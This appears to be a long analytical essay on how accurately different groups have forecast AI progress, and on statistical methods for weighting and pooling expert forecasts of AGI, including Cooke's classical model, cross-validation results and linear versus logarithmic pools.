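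Both groups underestimated AI progress on the four results the institute looked at, but specialists' forecasts were clearly better than superforecasters'. The results were the scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

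In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Since they badly underestimated three years of AI progress, they may have underestimated the next 23 as well. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had moved their forecasts to slightly earlier dates than the experts', which suggests they had noticed the earlier error.

### The forecasts for 2025

Readers of AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, did much better over one year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so later respondents had newer information than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers after the year ended.

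| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked, including o3's results | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
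| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents forecast benchmark scores well. Three of the five forecasts were either too low by more than a rounding error or too high by several points, but none missed by nearly as much as the 2021 MATH forecast. Respondents may have misjudged the cybersecurity test because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

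Respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many seemed to assume that revenue would grow by up to three times in a year. From the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, that would have produced a forecast of at most $19 billion, which was still too low because revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. Three of those questions had clear answers, all "yes". The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. The Brier score for the three is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill with much confidence, but the result contrasts sharply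 with that of the benchmark forecasts.

Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than conference authors do. Although they followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, their revenue forecasts were off by a factor of almost two.

### LEAP's first results

AI progress has already exceeded LEAP's forecasts for 2026. The benchmark rows below show Todd's forecasts as a panellist, because he reports that they were higher than most.

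| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
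| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had not expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, stood at 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it on 20 April. Panellists expected it to slightly more than double in eight months. It doubled in under three weeks, because METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos in April, so an average engineer there had an advantage over a superforecaster on this question.

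Todd gives two reasons for his own early forecasting errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

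Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, ran into the first problem again. In January 2026 the best model could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Two doublings would bring that to 20 hours by December, and three would bring it to 40. She forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. On 5 March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But few tasks in the test are that long, so the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and she may have given up on her forecast too soon.

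Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates look too common, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already be shown to be too low, but it can't yet be shown to be too high. For example, nobody in October could have marked Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by December as wrong, even if it turns out to be much too optimistic.

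Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so changes they had expected to take a year took about 18 months. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

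### Company leaders

Company leaders' public predictions have mostly missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven famous predictions. It states a test for each and uses AI models as a blind check on the verdicts. Five of the predictions had been settled by September 2026.

| Who | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | Deep learning beats radiologists within five years of 2016 | Missed |
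| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit |

None of the three predictions by leaders of AI companies came true. The only correct prediction came from a man who does not run an AI company. Three predictions are a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the "loudest" ones, which are probably more extreme than what the same people usually say.

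The verdicts also depend on how the site reads each claim. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should stop training them. The site tested whether demand for radiologists fell, and found that their number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes the advice about training, but it is weak evidence about whether software could read scans better. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and he gave no probability, so nobody can measure how wrong he was.

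Scoring forecasts as hits or misses also ignores how late something arrives. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. It wasn't, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. An error of a year or so is far smaller than the 2024 survey respondents' 28-year error about mathematics, even though the site marks it as a miss. Anyone who gives company leaders no weight because they "always miss" would have to give the researchers no weight either.

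Todd writes that if a leader said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. This correction multiplies the predicted wait by one to three. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years for human-level cognition, it would give two to nine years, but nobody has tested it on long forecasts, so it can't safely be extended to them.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

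In October 2026 Todd ranked the groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months. He put superforecasters and the public last, because they had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and most company leaders slightly overestimated it. This ranking contradicts the usual advice to trust people with good forecasting records and ignore people with something to sell.

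Todd's ranking agrees with the 2022 tournament on one point, that AI specialists beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks. He also scored himself and published his worst misses, which counts in his favour. But his comparison is much less rigorous than the tournament. He alone chose the handful of questions, after he knew most of the answers. The groups also weren't tested in the same way, because the panels forecast precise quantities on fixed dates, while the leaders' entries are remarks from interviews and essays. And Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a view to defend.

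The questions also overlap. FrontierMath scores, competitive programming scores and the time horizon all rise when the same new model comes out, so a group that wrongly expected a slow year would miss on all three because of one mistake. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress are therefore closer to a single test than to a dozen. Any group that habitually predicts fast progress would have done well over that period but badly in a slow year.

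LEAP could settle much of this. Ranking its groups by accuracy after several years of resolved questions, including ones where little happened, would provide far better evidence than Todd's.

### What the misses mean for AGI

People who agree on how accurate these forecasts were still disagree about what that implies. Todd points out that he and most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. A forecaster who looked only at benchmarks would conclude that AI is ahead of schedule, but economic growth alone would give them no reason to revise their forecast.

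In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. AI companies can train on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs with tests, but there is no automatic way to check whether a business strategy was wise. If open-ended work is the hard part of AGI, forecasters can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still predict correctly when AGI will arrive.

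Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of research task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' own data, with extrapolations of METR's benchmark for equally capable models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at two doublings a year, real research work would be about two and a half years behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The exact ratios are unreliable because the METR figures are extrapolated and the companies use different tasks, but measurement problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

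Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue even more than they underestimated progress on most benchmarks. The companies' sales grew nearly fivefold in 2025, and customers pay for AI because they find it useful. Some of that money comes from coding, where computers can check the results, and some comes from buyers who are experimenting, but sales should not have grown this much if AI were improving only on tests.

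The GDP forecasts were also much easier to get right, because predicting little change from the previous year is usually correct over a short period. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, about 0.3% of US GDP, so their revenue could be double or half what was forecast without visibly changing GDP growth. GDP is also a slow indicator of HLMI and FAOL, because businesses may take years to adopt machines that already exist.

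The misses are therefore a good reason to forecast earlier dates for verifiable work, which includes much of mathematics and programming. They are a weaker reason to move AGI forecasts by the same amount, because the right shift depends on how much open-ended work AGI requires, and LEAP's version of AGI requires a great deal.

### Whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner

Epoch AI found that, among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. If the forecasters who expected HLMI sooner had made better short-term forecasts, that would have been a reason to trust their dates.

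The test covers only part of the range of opinion. Nine in ten of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so even the timelines counted as "long" in this survey would be short almost anywhere else. The test can't show how well someone who expects AGI in 2100 would have forecast.

How forecasters rank also depends on the year. Suppose one tends to predict fast progress and another slow progress. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, they predict 50% and 30%, and the actual score is 41%, so they are about equally wrong. For the end of 2026, they predict 80% and 45%, and the score has already reached 94% by September. The first forecaster now looks far more skilled, though neither has changed their method. The misses in LEAP's forecasts for 2026 presumably favour panellists who expect AGI early in the same way, and slow progress in 2027 could reverse the ranking. This is a serious problem for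 weighting experts by their scores.

A long record of accurate benchmark forecasts might not show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI compared the views of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards AGI. Two people who disagree about this could both predict every score correctly for five years and still be decades apart on AGI.

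## Weighting experts by measured accuracy

Weighting experts by their forecasting records requires turning those records into numbers. The best-tested way to do this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised in the late 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it for questions they couldn't answer by measurement, such as how fast radioactive particles settle on the ground or how dangerous a volcano is.

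### How the classical model works

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the procedure. Experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't, and target questions, whose answers nobody can check in time. For every question, each expert gives three numbers, which they judge the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

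The calibration score measures how far the results depart from those shares. With N seed questions, expected shares p and actual shares s, the analyst adds up over the four intervals:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

An empty interval adds zero to T. T is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the one observed.

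Suppose Jonas and Kira each answer ten seed questions. Jonas's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Kira's contain 0, 2, 2 and 6, so six of the ten true answers are above her 95% value.

- Jonas: T = 20 × (0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, so C = 0.83
- Kira: T = 20 × (0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05)) = 23.3, so C = 0.00003

An expert could be well calibrated but useless by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that includes the truth and everyone's numbers, and usually widens it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of that range that each of an expert's intervals covers, the information score I is the average over the seed questions of:

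Σ p ln(p / r)

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. Jonas answers 20, 50 and 80, so his intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the range, and he scores 0.23. Kira answers 60, 65 and 70 and scores 1.76. For simplicity, suppose their answers to all ten questions are spread out like this.

An expert's weight is then C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values. For each value, the analyst pools the remaining experts' distributions by weighted average and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose pool scores best.

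| | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score (C) | 0.83 | 0.00003 |
| Information score (I) | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| C × I | 0.19 | 0.00006 |
| Share of the weight with no cut-off | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Kira's ranges are nearly eight times as informative, but Jonas gets about 3,000 times her weight. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, so calibration mostly determines the weights. Cooke and Goossens intended this. They use information mainly to separate experts who are about equally well calibrated. But with only ten questions, calibration depends a lot on luck. If one of the four answers just below Jonas's 95% value had landed above it, his calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.83.

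The model also favours different people than the Brier score does. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) describes two weather forecasters who each give 1,000 daily chances of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days when he says 5%, on 15% of the days when he says 15%, and so on. The second gives less than 50% to days that all stay dry and more than 50% to days that are all wet. She has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke uses the example to argue that a score for individual forecasts serves a different purpose from a weight. The example could just as well count against his model, because anyone who noticed the second forecaster's pattern could push all her forecasts to 0% or 100% and predict rain perfectly.

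### Tests in other fields

By 2006 the Delft group had data from 45 panels, in which 521 experts had given more than 67,000 probability distributions on subjects such as gas pipelines, food poisoning and space debris. The performance-weighted pool scored higher than a simple average of the experts in 44 of the 45 panels. However, weights should do well on the questions used to set them, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison judged the weights on those same questions and scored them with the model's own formula.

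Robert Clemen, a decision scientist at Duke University, raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

Cooke replied that removing single questions biases the test against performance weights, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on the removed question, which the pool must then predict. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give an example in which one person says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. The coin lands heads half the time, so they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail,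 the first person's weight rises from 50% to 80%, and the pool gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result came from this bias.

Cooke preferred to split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and use each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this by chance at 0.12%, but the probability of 20 or more wins is nearer 0.5%. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they come in pairs from the same panels. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible split for 62 studies. Colson and Cooke applied the same code to 33 newer studies, and judged the results mainly on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020)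 extended this analysis to 49 studies.

| Test | Performance weights ahead | Typical ratio of their score to the simple average's |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, same questions | 44 of 45 | – |
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 | – |
| Cooke, halves | 20 of 26 | – |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 45 of 62 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% splits | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% splits | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

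Performance weights therefore usually do better on new questions, though by less than the original comparison suggested. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the ratio was 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights and 1.44 on other questions. It also varied between panels, from 0.44 to about 7.5.

The score multiplies calibration by information, and the whole gain came from information. In the 49 studies, the weighted pools were slightly worse calibrated on new questions than simple averages (mean scores of 0.43 and 0.54), but their ranges were much narrower. An engineer deciding how high to build a dike may accept that trade. It is less attractive for AGI, because a narrower range is an improvement only if it still contains the truth, and timelines are already often falsely precise.

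Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the middle estimates were to the truth, which is probably what most readers of AGI forecasts care about. Their baseline was the average of the experts' own middle estimates. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and then taking the middle of the result, made the typical error about 32% smaller. Performance weights made it about 39% smaller. (The paper calls these reductions of 46% and 65%, but those figures are how much larger the baseline's error was than each method's.) Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions, which needs no seed questions. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by roughly another 12%.

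Weighting experts by measured accuracy can help only if some experts are really more skilled than others. To check this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the originals. If the experts differed only by luck, shuffling would not have changed the spread of scores. But the best experts in the real panels scored much better than the best in the shuffled ones, and the real panels' scores were more spread out. The odds against this happening by chance were at least a million to one. This is good evidence that skill carries over from one question to the next within a single study, but it doesn't show whether skill carries over from one decade to the next.

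Cooke helped to write most of these tests, and they mostly use his own measure of success. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) instead used the log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast gave to the true answer. On the Delft data, the paper's Bayesian method beat a randomly chosen expert, the simple average and the classical model more often than not, although the classical model came closest. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argued that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

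Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to answer every question honestly. With few seed questions, it doesn't always. Suppose an expert is confident that all ten true answers will fall inside her ranges, five above her middle estimates and five below. Her calibration score would be 0.55, because a calibrated expert should miss about one in ten. If she deliberately gives one range that is far too high, her score rises to 0.68. Cooke's proof that honest answers score best applies to averages over many questions, and few panels answer that many.

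### Other weights, and the simple average

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency in the early 2010s. It gave more weight to forecasters who had been accurate and who updated often. Colson and Cooke note that relying only on its superforecasters, the top 2% of more than 3,000 volunteers, gives everyone else a weight of zero. They count the project's success as support for performance weighting, but its volunteers forecast current events and soon learned the results. The project also had far more evidence about each person than ten seed questions provide.

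David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by how much they improve the group's forecast. For each past question, the analyst removes one person, recalculates the group's average and checks whether its Brier score gets worse. Suppose three people give a 90%, a 60% and a 30% chance to an event that then happens:

| | Forecast | Group's average without this person | Group's Brier score without this person | Contribution |
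|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 90% | 45% | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| Milo | 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Nora | 30% | 75% | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The group's score with everyone included is 0.16. Milo's contribution on this question is zero, even though he leaned the right way, because the group would still have said 60% without him. After many questions, the analyst drops anyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their averages. Giving no credit for redundant forecasts is appealing for AGI, where many sources repeat each other. In Budescu and Chen's own tests, the method beat a simple average. But if most forecasters expect slow progress and the year's progress turns out to be fast, the largest contributions will go to the few who always expect fast progress.

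A simple average is surprisingly hard for any of these schemes to beat. In the 1960s, economists worked out how to weight forecasts optimally from the size of their past errors. On real data, those weights often did no better than equal ones, and Clemen found the same pattern when he reviewed the research in 1989.

Weights estimated from past accuracy contain errors of their own. Take two unbiased forecasters whose errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the pooled forecast an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect weights would reduce the variance by only 4%. If an analyst must estimate the forecasters' variances from ten past questions, and the errors follow a bell curve, the estimated weights will beat equal weights slightly less than half the time. One time in ten, they will put less than about 34% or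 more than about 82% on the better forecaster, making the pooled variance at least 15% higher than with equal weights.

Cooke's results are consistent with this because the experts on his panels differ much more. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. Performance weighting is worthwhile when some experts are very poor and the seed questions can identify them, but not when the experts are about equally good. There are signs that experts on AI are about equally good. Among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, people with early and late dates for HLMI predicted the next year about equally well, so weighting them by accuracy would hardly have moved the group's date.

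### Has anyone used these methods to date AGI?

No published AGI date seems to come from the classical model or from the IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and privately revise their estimates, which are then aggregated. Researchers have used IDEA on other AI questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, uses it to estimate the parameters of AI risk models.

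The Delphi method is more common in AI forecasting. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of each other's answers between rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, covering health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. One of the 13 may have included a question about human-level AI, but none has become a standard source for AGI dates. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, which shares its title with the 2019 survey of conference authors, used Delphi to decide which questions about forecasting deserved study.

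The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to a Delphi study, since participants revised their forecasts over four stages. LEAP is the closest to a classical-model study. Cooke's formulas work just as well with LEAP's 25%, 50% and 75% values if each of the four intervals has an expected share of 25%. The institute could therefore calculate performance weights from its own records and publish a weighted AGI date beside the unweighted one.

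Part of the method doesn't suit AGI, however. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives can't name a year by which it is 95% likely to have arrived. The analyst would have to ask separately whether AGI will arrive and when, as LEAP does. Seed questions about quantities would provide little evidence about which experts are right about whether it will arrive.

### When every expert misses in the same direction

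The chi-square test assumes that seed questions are independent, but many AI benchmark scores rise together when a strong new model comes out.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured how such links between questions affect calibration scores. In simulations with 30 related questions, up to 39% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. The maximum rose to 68% with 100 questions, because the formula treated each added question as independent evidence. If every pair of questions in this model has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions carry less information than 15 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

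Shared surprises also make the weights unstable. Suppose Kira's colleague Lars underestimates AI progress almost as badly as she does, with 0, 2, 3 and 5 answers falling in his four intervals. The only difference is that one answer landed just below his 95% value and just above hers. His calibration score of 0.0006 is very poor, but it is about 17 times Kira's. If their ranges are equally informative, Lars gets 95% of the weight. Had a single AI model been released a month later, they could have received equal weights.

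Calleo found a real case like this. Fifteen experts answered 21 questions about political violence in different regions and periods, and all of them had calibration scores below 0.001. The classical model still gave one of them 98% of the weight. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and correcting for this reduced that expert's weight to 85%. The size of the correction depended on his assumptions about how the questions were related, but the panel remained poorly calibrated under every assumption he tried.

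The forecasters' shared underestimate of AI's benchmark scores for 2026 may reflect a lasting bias towards predicting slow progress, in which case their AGI dates are probably too late as well, or 2026 may have been an unusually fast year. Both explanations fit one year's data equally well, as Calleo notes of shared surprises in general. A statistical correction therefore can't settle which is right, and only evidence from other years can.

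In his simulations, correcting the scores made them fairer to the experts but did not make the pooled forecasts more accurate. On new questions, performance weights without a cut-off had errors 13% to 19% smaller than equal weights. Choosing the cut-off that looked best concentrated the weight on one or two experts and lost most of that gain. Anyone who weights AGI experts by their scores should probably do so without a cut-off.

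### Whether skill carries over to AGI dates

Cooke and Goossens say that the key question about any seed is whether performance on it is relevant to the target. They cite evidence that how well experts assign probabilities on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict how well they do so in their own field. If no relevant seeds exist, they advise replacing performance weights with a more modest goal, such as a census of what experts think. The surveys of conference authors are such a census.

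Some of the Delft studies relied on a similar extrapolation. In one on Dutch dikes, the seed questions were about how measured water levels compared with predicted ones at about two metres above the baseline. The target questions were about the same comparison for levels above three and a half metres, which are much rarer. An expert who understands the first probably has useful knowledge about the second, because both involve the same water and the same dikes. It is less clear that a benchmark score and AGI differ only in degree.

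An AGI date combines at least two judgements, and short-term seeds test only one of them. Suppose three experts all think that AI needs to get through nine more doublings in the length of task it can complete:

| | Time per doubling | Extra years for abilities that tests miss | AGI in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 4 months | 0 | 3 years |
| Noel | 6 months | 0 | 4.5 years |
| Olga | 4 months | 20 | 23 years |

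Two years of questions about task length would show whether Mina or Noel forecasts it more accurately, even though their AGI dates are only a year and a half apart. Mina and Olga would always get the same score because they would answer every question identically, despite AGI dates twenty years apart. If both forecast task length perfectly, the classical model would give them equal weight, and the pooled distribution would have one peak in three years and another in 23.

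Short-term forecasting records are still useful. An expert who is confidently and badly wrong about the next year, several years running, has shown that at least part of the reasoning behind their AGI date is faulty, so it is reasonable to give them low weight. It is much harder to justify high weight for someone who is merely good at predicting benchmark results, because nobody has checked the part of the forecast on which the experts disagree most. No one can directly test whether short-term accuracy carries over to AGI dates until AGI arrives, but researchers could check whether people who forecast AI well one year ahead also forecast it well five or ten years ahead. The 2016 survey of conference authors included ten-year milestones that have now come due, although a fair comparison would need enough one-year and ten-year forecasts from the same people.

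### What a sound seed set would contain

The seeds should cover the judgements that make up an AGI date, especially the ones that benchmarks leave out. For LEAP's version of AGI, which excludes physical work, a set might include:

| Kind of question | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The best score in a year's time on a test that AI mostly fails today | The speed of measurable progress |
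| Open-ended work | The share of real freelance projects that AI completes to the client's satisfaction | Whether test scores carry over to ordinary work |
| Whole jobs | The share of a large firm's accounts that AI prepares without human correction | Whether AI can replace a worker or only help one |
| Inputs | Spending on data centres, or the size of the largest training run | Whether the resources behind progress will keep growing |
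| Slow-moving effects | US productivity growth, or employment in an exposed occupation | Whether the expert can tell when little will change |

A forecast of HLMI would also need questions about robots. The open-ended and whole-job questions matter most, because Mina and Olga would finally disagree on them. They are also the hardest to write, since someone has to judge whether a client was satisfied or an account was correct. If organisers keep only the questions that are easy to score, they will have a set of benchmarks.

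The questions should also come from several years, preferably including one in which progress disappoints, so that both people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can be proved wrong. Calleo recommends recording what each seed question has in common with the others, such as its region, period and type of quantity. For AI, this could include the subject, the deadline and whether one new model could settle several questions at once. The analyst could then report how many independent questions the set is equivalent to, which may be little more than five if thirty seed questions depend on five model releases.

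Experts must know something about a seed question's subject but not its answer. The Delft study of space debris asked experts how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, but they had no year-by-year knowledge, so they gave much the same answer every time. AI company staff who have seen an unreleased model's results might already know the answers to seed questions about it. Questions about other companies' products, or about the wider economy, would be fairer.

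The assessment should include a simple trend line and treat its forecasts like those of another expert. In one Delft study, traders forecast the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They were very well calibrated, but their forecasts were no better than the historical average. AI experts who can't predict better than a line drawn through last year's scores haven't shown any skill that justifies giving them weight, even if they seem well calibrated.

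Finally, the deadlines should extend as far towards AGI as the organisers are willing to wait. Questions written now with deadlines one, two and five years away would produce the first scores at the end of 2027. The five-year questions would be the most relevant to AGI, but nobody could score them until late 2031, about two years after the latest date Hassabis gives for human-level AI.

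## Pooling sources that share information and biases

Nobody can score five-year questions about AI until late 2031, but a ministry writing a budget has to combine conflicting forecasts into one probability now, mostly without being able to weight them by accuracy. The formulas for this are simple, but they are hard to apply well because the forecasters have read the same papers and one another's forecasts, and some of them earn more if people believe AGI is close.

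### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If each forecaster gives a probability p and has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

pool = Σ w × p

A logarithmic pool works with odds, which are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 and one of 80% means odds of 4. It multiplies the forecasters' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

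odds of the pool = Π (p / (1 − p))^w

The two pools nearly agree unless someone is close to certain. Take two imaginary conference authors from opposite ends of the range that Adamczewski found for full automation by 2048, and give them equal weight:

| Pavel | Rita | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 30% | 4% |
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

If Pavel has a good argument for 0.1% rather than 1%, his answer should move the pooled estimate, as it does in a logarithmic pool. But people who fill in surveys often write 0% when they mean "very unlikely". At least half of the respondents who were asked for the chance of full automation within ten years answered 0%. A logarithmic pool of their answers would be exactly 0%, whatever the rest had said. The linear pool is safer for a survey like this, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress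 in AI* (2023) uses it for the 2047 date.

80,000 Hours offers a comparison that also favors the linear pool. If 30% of experts say your plane is going to explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to board. Suppose the worried experts are 99% sure of an explosion and the others give it a 1% chance. The linear pool puts the risk at 30%, and the logarithmic pool puts it at 14%. Few people would board at either risk, but the logarithmic pool's estimate is about half the linear pool's.

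With a few careful forecasters, the logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same result whether they take account of new evidence before or after pooling. The linear pool can give different results. Suppose a new result doubles everyone's odds of full automation by 2048. Pavel goes from 1% to 2% and Rita from 60% to 75%, so their linear pool is now 38.5%. But doubling the odds of their old linear pool, which was 30.5%, gives 47%. The linear pool is convenient in a different way, because its figures for separate periods always add up. The chance of AGI by 2030 plus the chance of AGI between 2031 and 2040 equals the chance by 2040.

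### Extremizing

Either kind of pool can be too cautious. Suppose four forecasters all start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all four pieces would be at about 97%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3 and all four together multiply them by about 30.

Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In this example, the right power is 4. If all four forecasters had read the same piece of evidence, the right power would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The Good Judgment Project extremized its volunteers' pooled forecasts of world events, about which different people could easily know different things.

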